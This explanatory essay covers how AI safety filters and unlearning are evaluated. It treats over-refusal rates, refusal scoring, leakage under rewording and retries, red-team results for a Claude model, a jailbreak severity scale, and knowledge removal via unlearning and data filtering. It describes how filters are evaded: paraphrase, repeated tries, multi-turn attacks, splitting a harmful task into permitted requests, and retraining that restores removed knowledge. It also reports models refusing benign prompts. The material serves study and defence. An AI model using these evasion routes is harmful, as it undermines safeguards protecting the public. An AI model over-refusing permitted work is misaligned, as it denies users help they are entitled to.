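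A more persuasive test tried four other system prompts on five models, using 36 of the biology prompts. The refusal rates of the two Claude models varied by less than 7 percentage points across the system prompts, while those of the other three models varied by between 27 and 87. The Claude models refused every borderline and dual-use prompt regardless of the instructions, as an outside filter would. An instruction vouching for the user as a qualified researcher didn't help either, and with it Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 62% of the benign prompts, up from 42%. These results are about Anthropic's service in May 2026, and the same models could have quite different refusal rates behind a different filter.

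### Changing only the wording

A person whose question is refused may rephrase it, so it matters whether a model refuses consistently. Anonto and colleagues took 2,000 prompts from earlier over-refusal datasets, including OR-Bench, and generated five rewordings of each. They discarded rewordings that differed too much or too little from the original, or whose risk scores were too high or too low.

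The confusion rate is based on comparing each refused prompt with the five accepted prompts closest to it in meaning. Each comparison measures how far apart the model's representations of the words are, how much its next-word predictions differ, and how much more predictable one prompt is to the model than the other. A weighted sum of these measures gives a score, and the confusion rate is the share of refused prompts with an average score of at least 0.75.

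Mistral 7B refused 499 of 10,724 prompts and Qwen 3 8B refused 500, but their confusion rates were 41% and 0.4%, respectively. The paper concludes that Mistral's refusals often contradict its other decisions, even though the two models have the same false positive rate.

That contrast depends a lot on the threshold of 0.75, which is just above Mistral's average score of 0.74 and further above Qwen's 0.67. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a threshold of 0.70 would give confusion rates of about 83% for Mistral and 19% for Qwen. The score also rises when the model processes the refused and accepted prompts more differently, so two nearly identical prompts with opposite outcomes would score close to zero, even though they are the clearest kind of inconsistency. Counting how often a model accepts some versions of a prompt and refuses others would be more direct. ParaGuard's groups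 of rewordings are well suited to that, but the paper doesn't report it.

The paper also finds a higher confusion rate for refusals of safe-looking paraphrases than for refusals of risky-looking ones, at around 60% compared with 28%. But the rate was 27% for low-risk prompts that shared fewer characters with the original, so overlap in wording may matter more than risk. Each group contained at most about 32 refusals.

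### Deciding what counts as a refusal

Phrase matching is the way to score refusals that takes the least computation. It searches for stock phrases such as "I apologize" or "I cannot provide", so it misses responses that decline in other words or answer a different question. When Cui and colleagues compared it with GPT-4 on samples from six models, it found fewer refusals for every model. The gap was largest for one version of GPT-3.5-turbo, where phrase matching counted 35% of responses as refusals and GPT-4 counted 40%. Phrase matching can also count helpful answers as refusals, because their list includes "It's important to note", which could easily introduce a helpful answer.

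Model judges handle unusual wording better, but they can fail badly. In the system-prompt test by Weidener and colleagues, one judge labelled 58% of the answers it graded as non-responsive, though those answers contained long technical text. DeepSeek R1's refusal rate with no system prompt is 93% if those labels count as refusals and 15% without them.

Measured refusal rates depend on how refusal is defined, even when the judges work correctly. The methods section of *RefusalBench* defines refusals as direct refusals plus non-responsive answers, but its main results use direct refusals plus indirect ones, in which the model deflects or answers a narrower question. GPT-5.4 Mini's refusal rate on dual-use prompts is 31% by the first definition and 42% by the second.

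Partial answers don't fit a yes-or-no score. In the benign tier, the 18 models in the main run (the researchers added the nineteenth later) together refused 20% of the time, and counting partial answers as refusals raises this to 38%. The higher figure better reflects the experience of a scientist who needed the missing part. In the dual-use tier, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave partial answers to 64% of prompts. The researchers haven't yet graded the content of these answers, which could be harmless background or a full protocol with a warning.

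A fallback to a weaker model is even easier to miss, because a scorer that reads only the text will record a polite answer as full compliance. If the system announces the switch, an evaluator can log the notice and count it as over-refusal. Otherwise, the evaluator would have to grade the quality of the answers and compare them with what the stronger model can do.

People also disagree about which prompts are harmless. Cui and colleagues had two experts check the hard set, and at least one expert flagged 38 of the 1,319 prompts (2.9%). The researchers considered only about nine of these debatable, including one about legal ways to bypass customs. A few doubtful labels hardly affect the score of a model that refuses 90% of the set. But Llama-3.1-70B refused only 3%, so doubtful prompts could account for most of its apparent over-refusal. Hired workers were less consistent than the experts.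 In a separate trial with 100 prompts, three workers agreed with one another only 43% of the time.

OR-Bench rejected Claude 3 Opus as one of its judges of prompt safety because it labelled as toxic many prompts that the other judges considered safe, such as a request for money-making ideas that were morally ambiguous but not necessarily illegal. It agreed with Llama-3-70B on only 56% of prompts. Some of the over-refusal that OR-Bench found in Claude models was therefore a disagreement about policy, which the benchmark settled by choosing more permissive judges.

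## How is leakage measured when requests are reworded?

The simplest way to measure leakage is to collect some target requests, send each one to the system once and count how many get through. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model's classifiers "fully saturate", or reach the ceiling on, a fixed set of harmful hacking examples used for this kind of test. Anthropic adds that it does not expect the classifiers to be perfectly robust.

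The two statements are compatible because the prompts in a fixed test don't change after a refusal, whereas people change theirs. *MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) introduces a four-turn test for medical chatbots because real users push back after a refusal, add urgency and invoke authority, while most tests stop after one prompt. Harmless users reword their questions too, so persistence alone doesn't identify an attacker. Recall on a fixed set still helps catch crude failures, but it overstates the protection against anyone who tries again.

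### Rewording as a shift in scores

In the d′ = 3 example, a threshold of 2.326 blocks 1% of harmless requests and 75% of target requests. If attackers paraphrase their requests and the average target score falls from 3 to 2, the average target request scores below the threshold and recall drops to Φ(2 − 2.326), or about 37%. The false positive rate is still 1% because the harmless scores don't change.

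| Average target score | Recall when 1% of harmless requests are blocked | Harmless requests blocked to get recall back to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (original wording) | 75% | 1% |
| 2 | 37% | 9% |
| 1 | 9% | 37% |

A developer who kept testing with the original wording would still measure 75% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and would not see that half of the protection was gone. Lowering the threshold can restore recall, but in the milder case this multiplies over-refusal by nine.

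Real paraphrases lower the score by different amounts, and some raise it. A paraphrase can also make the answer less useful to the attacker, because the model may misinterpret the request or respond more vaguely. An evaluator therefore has to grade the answer as well as check whether the block fired, and the grading standard affects the result. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without its classifiers or a system prompt, 5.3% of responses to harmful requests counted as failures. In one scenario, the model declined to give an injection dose but explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic calls this grading deliberately conservative, and a drug charity might count the same answer as a success.

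### Retries, and why they are not independent

In the original example, 25% of target requests leak, but that figure is for one try. If an attacker makes ten tries and each has an independent 25% chance of success, the chance that the system blocks all ten is 0.75 to the tenth power, or 5.6%, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 94% of the time. With paraphrases that leak 63% of the time, three independent tries give the attacker about a 95% chance of at least one success.

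Keeping the chance of at least one leak in ten tries to 25% would require a leakage rate of about 2.8% per try. The d′ = 3 detector could achieve that only by blocking about 14% of harmless requests.

Ten versions of one request have the same subject, so a classifier that recognises the first is likely to recognise the others. Suppose half of all target requests leak 5% of the time and the other half 45%. The average leak rate is 25%, but over ten tries attackers succeed 70% of the time, not the 94% expected if each try had an independent 25% chance of leaking. In the extreme case, a quarter of requests always leak and the rest never do, so retrying gains nothing.

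Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who sees which versions the system blocks can make the next one better than a random guess. The developer can also react, for example by suspending an account after repeated blocks, although a determined attacker may have other accounts. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than 94%. Evaluators can measure it directly by letting an attacker try repeatedly and recording how often at least one try works.

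People often use "the leakage rate" for two different quantities. Average-case leakage is the share of wordings in a specified collection that get through. It describes people who ask once or twice without much thought. Worst-case leakage depends on whether an attacker could find any wording that gets through. A system could leak only one wording in a thousand and still fail completely in the worst case, if every forbidden request had one such wording and attackers could find it.

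Nobody can test every wording, so a worst-case test measures how hard it was for a particular team to find a leak. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a think-tank analysis, reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak of the original Fable 5 for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to longer work by AI agents within days. A less skilled team might have found nothing in the same time, which would have made the safeguards look stronger.

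### What counts as one leak?

Evaluators can count leaks by request, by session, by completed task or by method. Suppose testers send 1,000 forbidden requests in 20 sessions of 50, and ten requests leak, each in a different session. The leakage rate is 1% by request and 50% by session. If none of the ten answers was enough to complete the tester's task, the rate is 0% by completed task.

Counting leaked requests makes sense when one answer does all the harm. An attack on a computer network takes many steps, so counting completed tasks comes closer to measuring the harm. A third option is to count jailbreak methods, because one universal jailbreak, a technique that works on a wide range of forbidden requests, can be worse than hundreds of isolated leaks. Anyone who has it can expect most later requests to succeed and can share it with others.

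Testing longer conversations instead of single requests made a large difference in Anthropic's child-safety results for Fable 5.1, again without classifiers or a system prompt. The model responded harmlessly to 99.9% of single harmful requests but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of longer conversations. With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer app, both figures were at or near 100%.

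In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for the network company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models. They tested the models without the filters or system prompts that a finished product would have. Depending on the model, 2% to 65% of single-turn attacks and 8% to 88% of multi-turn attacks succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked least in single-turn attacks (2.2%), but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite leaked least in multi-turn attacks (7.9%, against 11.2% for Opus 4.5). Gemini 3 Pro's leakage rose from 18% in single-turn attacks to 73% in multi-turn attacks.

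Multi-turn attacks were not more successful against every model. All three Nova models leaked less in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test, and Nova Lite's rate fell by 35 percentage points. Extra turns shouldn't make an attacker less successful, since they can open with the single-turn prompt and stop if it works. The two tests must therefore differ in another way, such as the requests used or how successes are counted. Conley and Chang divide successes by attacks, and conversations averaged about 4.8 attacks each, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be well above the published rates.

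### The tests of Claude Fable 5.1

The robustness tests that Anthropic reported for Fable 5.1 in September 2026 are closer to how a real attacker works. They give the attacker a fixed hacking goal but leave the wording open.

Anthropic's internal test uses another AI model, one with no safety training, as the attacker. The attacker is instructed to act like a human tester trying to get offensive hacking help, and it can call the protected model 400 times per task. It can tell when a request is blocked and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else, so its attempts are far from independent. Each task has a concrete goal inside a sealed-off computing environment, such as encrypting a victim's files for ransom, and a program checks whether the attacker achieved it. Anthropic ran the test eight times per model and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. It also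 retested the older models because it had changed some of the tasks and improved the grading.

Trajectory Labs, an outside company, spent roughly 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. Each task was to reproduce an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) for a publicly documented vulnerability. The testers got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak, but they reported 11 possible breaks across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that one was patching work, which its policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that the policy also permits. Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit. The other four did, but only with a second, less capable model supplying the critical steps.

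By Anthropic's account, none of the 11 reported breaks contained a forbidden request that the system should have blocked, yet four sessions ended with a working exploit. Anthropic decided which requests were permitted, and it has an obvious interest in how they were classified. It expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results unaided. Running the weaker model alone on the same tasks would test that and show how much Fable 5.1 had contributed.

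A second company, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 manual and automated prompts and obtained nothing it could turn into a weapon. It described the model's refusals in cyber tasks as "consistently restrictive". This suggests low leakage, but the same description would fit a system that blocked nearly all hacking-related requests.

Gray Swan, a security company, used an automated attacker trained on many known strategies. In one test, the attacker sought useful information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries, and succeeded on two of the dual-use queries and none of the harmful ones. This result is more informative than 99% recall on a fixed test, because the attacker could change its approach. In another test, Gray Swan gave the model 24 code files with known vulnerabilities. The attacker got the model to identify the flaws and sometimes demonstrate them, which the policy allows. It did not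 get the model to produce a working exploit.

All of these results depend on the attackers' skill and patience, and they apply to one version of the safeguards. Anthropic released a successor two months later (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the figures no longer describe its newest public model.

### Harm made from permitted requests

The divided tasks in the Trajectory Labs test are a different problem from paraphrase. A paraphrased request still asks for the target concept, so a better classifier could learn to recognise it. When an attacker divides a task, each request may be exactly what a defender or a student would ask. If attackers and legitimate users send the same requests, those requests get the same scores. The likelihood ratio is then 1, d′ is 0 and the ROC curve is the diagonal, so any threshold blocks the same share of each group.

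Suppose an attacker needs answers to five such requests, and the threshold blocks 1% of harmless ones. If the blocks are independent, the attacker gets all five answers 95% of the time. To stop half of these attackers, the developer would have to block about 13% of the defenders' and students' requests, assuming an attacker gives up after one block. If the attacker can reword the blocked request, the developer would have to block more.

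The Neyman-Pearson lemma doesn't help because it only describes how best to use the available evidence, and a single request contains no evidence of the attacker's purpose. The developer needs other evidence, such as the rest of the conversation, the account's history or proof of the user's identity. But an attacker can spread the work over separate conversations, and the developer can't see what someone does with a competitor's model.

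A policy that forbade the individual pieces would stop some of these attacks, but it would also forbid the defenders' requests.

### Some leaks are worse than others

So far, a leak has been a yes-or-no event, even though a leaked textbook paragraph does much less harm than a new way into a widely used operating system. In mid-2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores each jailbreak technique on four axes.

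| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | The output is at expert level, or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

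The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if nobody can fix the problem soon or if a single output is dangerous enough by itself.

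Capability gain depends on the tools available at the time of the assessment. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software, disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before then would have been serious. The same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today, because every scanner can detect Log4Shell. In June 2026, Anthropic similarly called a bypass reported by Amazon researchers minor, partly because weaker models could find the same flaws.

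This rule is reasonable for a developer deciding what to fix first, since closing a leak achieves little if the same answer is freely available elsewhere. It works less well for the industry as a whole. If two companies' models leak the same dangerous ability, each company can count the other's model as an existing tool and score its own leak at zero. The score would also fall whenever a competitor released an equally capable model with poor safeguards, even though the public would be in more danger.

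Adding the scores is also questionable, because a well-known trick with a small capability gain could outrank a secret one with a very large gain. Addition would make sense if each point on any axis multiplied the danger by about the same factor, since adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. Anthropic describes the scale as logarithmic in spirit, but someone would have to check that a point of discoverability raises the danger as much as a point of capability gain.

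Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has been used to rate software flaws for nearly two decades. CVSS scores don't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected system does, and the US government has stopped using them to set deadlines for repairs. The four CJS axes omit the same things, so a jailbreak gets the same score whether the model answers customers' questions or controls a company's servers. Anthropic could reply that it can't know every customer's set-up, and that active exploitation does affect how urgently it plans to respond. The article's author helped found a rival scoring system.

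CNAS proposed four somewhat different axes for the US government to use. One is "depth", which is whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a longer conversation or an extended task by an AI agent. The Anthropic draft has no separate axis for this, although depth could affect the capability gain. CNAS also wants government agencies to reproduce and assess each jailbreak themselves. That would help address another of Resilient Cyber's objections, that the companies drafting the CJS scale are the ones whose models it will be used to judge.

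## What does removing a subject from the model do to nearby knowledge?

A filter leaves the model's knowledge in place, so anyone who gets past it can still get a full answer. Developers can try to prevent this by removing the subject from the model, but its answers on nearby subjects may then get worse, and a count of refusals won't show that.

### Two test scores in place of two error rates

Evaluators test the model before and after the removal, with one test on the target concept and another on benign neighbouring concepts. Most of these tests are multiple-choice with four options, so guessing scores about 25%, and only the part of a score above 25% reflects knowledge. If the target score drops from 65% to 35%, the model has lost 30 of its 40 points above chance, or 75%. If the neighbour score drops from 65% to 61%, it has lost 4 of those 40 points, or 10%.

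Those two percentages work like an operating point, with the share of target knowledge removed as recall and the share of neighbour knowledge lost as the false positive rate. Measuring again with weaker and stronger versions of the change gives a trade-off curve. A method that removed equal shares of both kinds of knowledge would lie on the diagonal, like a filter that blocks at random.

Such a curve takes far more work to draw than an ROC curve, because each new point usually requires another altered model, whereas a classifier's existing scores can be reused at any threshold. The percentages also can't be read as shares of requests, since an attacker or a researcher who needs ten facts may fail for lack of one.

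### Unlearning in a finished model

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, hacking and chemistry, which many researchers now use to measure how much of the targeted knowledge a model still has. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, Li, Pan and colleagues asked about precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge. Some of this knowledge is also valuable to harmless users. Gene therapy, for example, relies on viral vectors. A lower WMDP score is therefore partly a loss of nearby knowledge, even when a developer reports it as a success.

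The same researchers proposed an unlearning method called CUT. They gave the model one prompt that called it a novice at a topic, such as penetration testing, and another that called it an expert. Subtracting the model's internal activations (the numbers that one layer passes to the next) for the second prompt from those for the first gave a "novice direction". They then trained the model on hazardous text, to push its activations in that direction, and on ordinary text, to keep its activations where they were. The training minimised the sum of two squared distances:

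loss = ‖new − (original + c × novice direction)‖² on hazardous text + α × ‖new − original‖² on ordinary text

Here c sets the size of the push, and α sets how strongly the training protects everything else. Together with the number of training steps, they act as the threshold. Li and colleagues used a c of 50, and chose an α of 5,000 for one model and 7 for another, so a setting that suits one model may be useless for the next. In later versions of the paper, they pushed towards a random direction instead and renamed the method RMU. The results below are for CUT.

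| Test | Zephyr-7B, before and after | Yi-34B, before and after | Share of above-chance score that Yi-34B lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology (target) | 65.5% → 29.3% | 76.3% → 30.9% | 88% |
| Virology | 52.4% → 22.9% | 56.6% → 27.7% | 91% |
| College biology | 65.3% → 64.6% | 88.2% → 81.9% | 10% |
| WMDP hacking (target) | 42.9% → 24.9% | 45.8% → 29.2% | 80% |
| Computer security | 63.0% → 50.0% | 84.0% → 46.0% | 64% |
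| College computer science | 50.0% → 47.0% | 67.0% → 52.0% | 36% |
| All of MMLU | 58.5% → 57.0% | 72.9% → 69.0% | 8% |

CUT looks excellent on Yi-34B when college biology is used as the neighbouring subject, because the model lost 88% of the target knowledge but only 10% of its college biology. However, it lost a slightly larger share of its virology knowledge, which is also nearby, than of the target knowledge. Li and colleagues acknowledge that CUT "unlearns too much" and removes introductory knowledge of both virology and computer security.

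The training had no term that specifically protected virology, since the ordinary text came from Wikipedia. The researchers had collected harmless biology papers for this, but found that CUT worked better when the ordinary text was unlike the hazardous text. Training on related papers risked reteaching the model what it had just unlearned.

Removing some subjects damages nearby knowledge less than removing others. When Li and colleagues made Zephyr-7B unlearn law, its jurisprudence score dropped from 71% to 32%. Unlearning economics lowered its econometrics score from 46% to 37%. Unlearning physics lowered its mathematics score only from 35% to 34%, but that score had started just ten points above chance, so it had little room to fall.

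### Why a general test hides local damage

MMLU, the last row of the table, is a general knowledge test with 57 subjects, including virology. If all the subjects counted equally, Zephyr-7B's 29.5-point drop in virology would lower its average by about half a point. A developer who looked only at the overall MMLU score could remove all of a model's virology knowledge and report almost no loss.

Researchers still rely on the overall score. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) and *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) both use accuracy on WMDP and MMLU to evaluate how well hazardous knowledge is unlearned, and both test on Zephyr-7B, a 2023 model. Those two scores can't distinguish a method that removes only the hazardous knowledge from one that destroys the model's knowledge of virology.

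A near-neighbour test for a biology block would start with harmless questions that draw on the same knowledge as the target, such as how to grow a weakened virus for a vaccine, then move to less closely related topics, first immunology and then cell biology. Reporting each group's results separately would show how far the damage spreads. For a hacking block, the closest group would be defensive work, such as finding and patching a flaw or recognising an intrusion in a server's logs.

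The model has to be good at these tasks before the removal, or the test will miss the loss, as it may have done with physics and mathematics. The test also needs enough questions, because a model that knows the answers to 60% of such questions could easily score anywhere from 50% to 70% by luck on a test of 100. Some tasks should require a full answer, since a model may still recognise the right multiple-choice option after it has lost the ability to plan an experiment. The developer shouldn't use the test questions, or text close to them, as the ordinary text in training, because that would protect the tested facts but not the rest of the field.

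### Filtering the training data

Unlearning is meant to undo something the model has already learned, whereas filtering keeps hazardous documents out of the training data. When filtering, the developer discards any document that scores above a chosen threshold.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic used a small classifier to rate documents for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At each of several cut-offs, they trained a pair of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They plotted the remaining share of the harmful score against the remaining share of each harmless score, which is the same trade-off curve with both axes reversed.

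At a cut-off of 0.939, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so accuracy above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Both accuracies have a margin of 0.4 points, and if that is a standard error, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 22% to 44%. None of the harmless scores fell significantly, but about two thirds of the measured hazardous knowledge remained in the model.

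Chen and colleagues tested fairly closely related knowledge, using the chemistry and biology questions in MMLU, and found that most of the harm from overly aggressive filtering was there. But they don't give a separate virology score, and virology scores can collapse while general biology scores hold up, as happened under CUT.

An accurate document classifier doesn't guarantee an effective filter. The most accurate of the six classification methods that Chen and colleagues compared was a large model with written instructions, but it was too expensive to run on all the data. They tried it as a second check on documents that the small classifier had flagged, and the resulting model scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than one trained with no filter. They suspect that real documents differ from the artificial ones they had used to compare classifiers. The number of harmless documents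 discarded is also an imperfect measure of lost knowledge, because losing a paper matters much more if it was the only clear account than if many others teach the same facts.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered much more aggressively. The first stage flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which caught about 8.4% of the main training documents. The strong filter discarded every flagged document, including 9.4% of the documents in a shorter final phase of training. A weaker filter treated the main data the same way but passed the flagged documents from the final phase to a classifier, which judged nearly half of them to be wrongly flagged, so the filter removed only 5.0% of that phase's documents.

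The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and deliberately erred on the side of removing too much. They report that filtering was competitive with the best methods for finished models, caused no observed loss of unrelated abilities, and added less than 1% to the computation. Virology is related to the removed material, so the vaccine researcher would need to test it separately.

A finer filter could preserve more nearby knowledge by removing individual words or passages instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested this with medicine as the subject to remove. For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the filter slowed learning in medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have. The effect grew with model size, which suggests that results from small models may understate how much filtering affects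 both the target subject and knowledge closely tied to it.

Companies disclose little about their filters. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about how they train models. OpenAI did say that it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the training data for its 2025 open-weight model. To judge how much such a filter harms nearby knowledge, outsiders would need the model's scores on neighbouring subjects at the chosen cut-off.

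### Steering or confining what the model represents

CUT works by changing the model's internal representations. Circuit breaking, a related method that O'Brien and colleagues also tested, trains small add-on components at several layers of the network. The training keeps activations on harmless examples as they were and rotates those on harmful examples until they are at right angles to their original direction, which is meant to disrupt the model's processing of the subject. The balance between these two aims serves as the threshold.

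A developer can also leave the model's weights unchanged and remove a direction from its activations each time it runs. The steering strength is then the threshold, and the developer can change it without retraining.

Simple geometry shows why removing a subject affects its nearest neighbours most. Suppose a model represents the target concept as one direction, and that virology has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Cell biology has a similarity of 0.2. Removing the target direction completely leaves virology with √(1 − 0.8²), or 60%, of its original length, and cell biology with 98%. Removal at half strength leaves the target with 50% of its length and virology with 72%. Real models don't store subjects this simply, and the length of a representation doesn't measure skill. But as long as two subjects share a direction, removing it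 more strongly damages both.

Confinement is meant to avoid the overlap by keeping dual-use knowledge in a separable part of the model. With filtered data, a developer who wanted to give vetted scientists the missing knowledge would have to train a second model. Anthropic has proposed a method called GRAM that could make such access control more robust. The company hasn't tested it on its largest models or applied it to any Claude model, and its experiments measured how well a model predicts text, not how well it does real tasks. Anthropic warns that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that neither GRAM nor data filtering could separate them cleanly.

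### What comes back after removal

Unlearning does little good if it only hides the knowledge. Li and colleagues attacked Yi-34B, before and after unlearning, with an automated search for text that would make it comply. The search succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps. This result is encouraging, but they tried only one biology prompt and one hacking prompt.

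Paraphrasing a question or changing its format can sometimes recover some of the lost accuracy, because training on particular texts may suppress their wording more than the underlying facts. O'Brien and colleagues prepared alternative versions of the WMDP biology questions because models can exploit shortcuts in multiple-choice tests. A score near 25% on the original questions is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

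Brief retraining recovers more. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several hundred steps or fewer can consistently undo the existing protections for finished models. Even retraining on unrelated material, such as school mathematics, can bring some knowledge back. Li and colleagues restored a model's WMDP hacking score by retraining it on computing text, but they call that text the harmless collection in one place and the hazardous one in another. If it was the harmless collection, a business could accidentally undo the unlearning while adapting the model to ordinary programming.

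The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as the earlier methods withstood. They could still use dangerous information that a user put into the conversation. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied documents. Because the models can use supplied information, the vaccine researcher can paste in papers missing from the training data, provided she knows which ones are relevant.

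### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI used data removal on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It was preparing to publish the model's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify the model, and did so in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). A developer can't enforce a filter or a fallback on copies that other people run, so changes inside the model matter more.

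According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the model's growing hacking ability to security material in the general data for an intermediate stage of training and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested whether the model could turn recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel into working exploits within three attempts.

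| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

The removal lowered the score by 9.5 points, the difference between the last two rows. The released model kept about five sixths of the improvement over K3. NIST, the US standards agency, found that K3 itself outperformed the most capable open-weight hacking model of June 2026, so even the baseline was not harmless. Allowing three attempts makes the effect of the removal look smaller. If attempts were independent and all tasks equally hard, success on a single attempt would have dropped from about 54% to 43%.

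AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a narrower goal than eliminating the skill. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, by Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's rival open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the tasks. The removal therefore moved K3.1 Pro from above an existing open model to below it. Moonshot chose its operating point relative to competitors, which permits more hacking ability every time a competitor releases a stronger model.

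It is harder to find out how much the removal harmed harmless users. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 61.2% on an internal test of long coding projects, up from 55.95% for K3, and 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, an outside test of coding agents. The released model codes well, but these scores don't show how much the removal weakened its coding, because K3.1 Pro also had much more training than K3, which could hide a loss. A comparison of versions with and without the removal would be more informative, but Maier's account gives one only for exploits.

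Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check their own software, including old code that rarely gets a security review. Defenders doing this use much of the same skill as attackers, at least up to the point of writing the exploit. The 9.5-point drop may reflect weaker detection of flaws, which would also hurt defenders, or only weaker exploit writing, which would mean the removal was well targeted. The most important test here is a defensive one that runs both versions on a set of flaws to find and patch, which would help distinguish these possibilities.

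It is also unclear how long the removal will last. The *Deep Ignorance* models were never trained on the filtered documents, whereas K3.1 Pro builds on K3, and Moonshot describes removing data only from later stages of training. Retraining might therefore restore K3.1 Pro's hacking skill more easily than it restored biology knowledge in the *Deep Ignorance* models.

### Image generators

Suppressing content in image generators causes both visible and hidden problems. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested for the visible problem, over-refusal, using 4,600 harmless prompts that look harmful, in nine categories, and 1,785 harmful prompts. They found that several leading generators over-refused in many categories, much as researchers had found with text models.

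They also tried rewriting the harmless prompts to avoid refusals, but this often changed what the user had asked for. For example, a theatre designer who asks for a picture of a bloodstained stage dagger might get a clean one. This would count as one fewer refusal, even though the designer still doesn't have the picture.

Concept erasure can cause similar hidden damage. The developer retrains an image generator so that naming a concept, such as a painter's style, no longer produces it. Related concepts can share the internal features that the retraining changes, so the generator may reproduce similar painters' styles less accurately. It still returns a picture for every prompt, so evaluators have to compare images in those styles from before and after the erasure. Checking only unrelated subjects, such as cars and landscapes, could miss the damage, which is also the problem with relying on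 MMLU.

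## What changes when harmful requests are rare?

Recall and the false positive rate each describe one group of requests, so a developer can measure both without knowing how large the groups are. Someone deciding whether to suspend the account behind a blocked request needs to know the chance that the request sought the target concept. This is the positive predictive value, which machine-learning researchers usually call precision. It depends heavily on prevalence, the share of all requests that seek the target concept.

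### A block as evidence

Let p be the prevalence, R the recall and F the false positive rate. The system correctly blocks a share p × R of all requests and wrongly blocks a share (1 − p) × F. The positive predictive value is the correct blocks divided by all blocks:

positive predictive value = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Written as odds, it is simpler:

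odds after a block = p/(1 − p) × R/F

Suppose the d′ = 3 detector receives one million requests, of which 100 are for the target. The odds that a given request is for the target are 1 to 9,999. With the threshold set to block 1% of harmless requests, recall is 75%, so the odds for a blocked request are 75 times higher, about 1 to 133.

| False positive rate | Targets caught, out of 100 | Harmless requests blocked | Positive predictive value |
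|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91 | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 75 | 10,000 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 46 | 1,000 | 4.4% |
| 0.01% | 24 | 100 | 19% |

For half of its blocks to be right, the detector would need a threshold so high that it caught only about 10 of the 100 targets.

A filter with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. At the 1% setting, it stops three quarters of the target requests and lets through 99% of the harmless ones. But a developer who suspended every blocked user at that setting would be punishing harmless people more than 99% of the time. Whether stopping 75 target requests justifies 10,000 over-refusals depends on how much worse a leak is than an over-refusal.

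### Computer security and medicine

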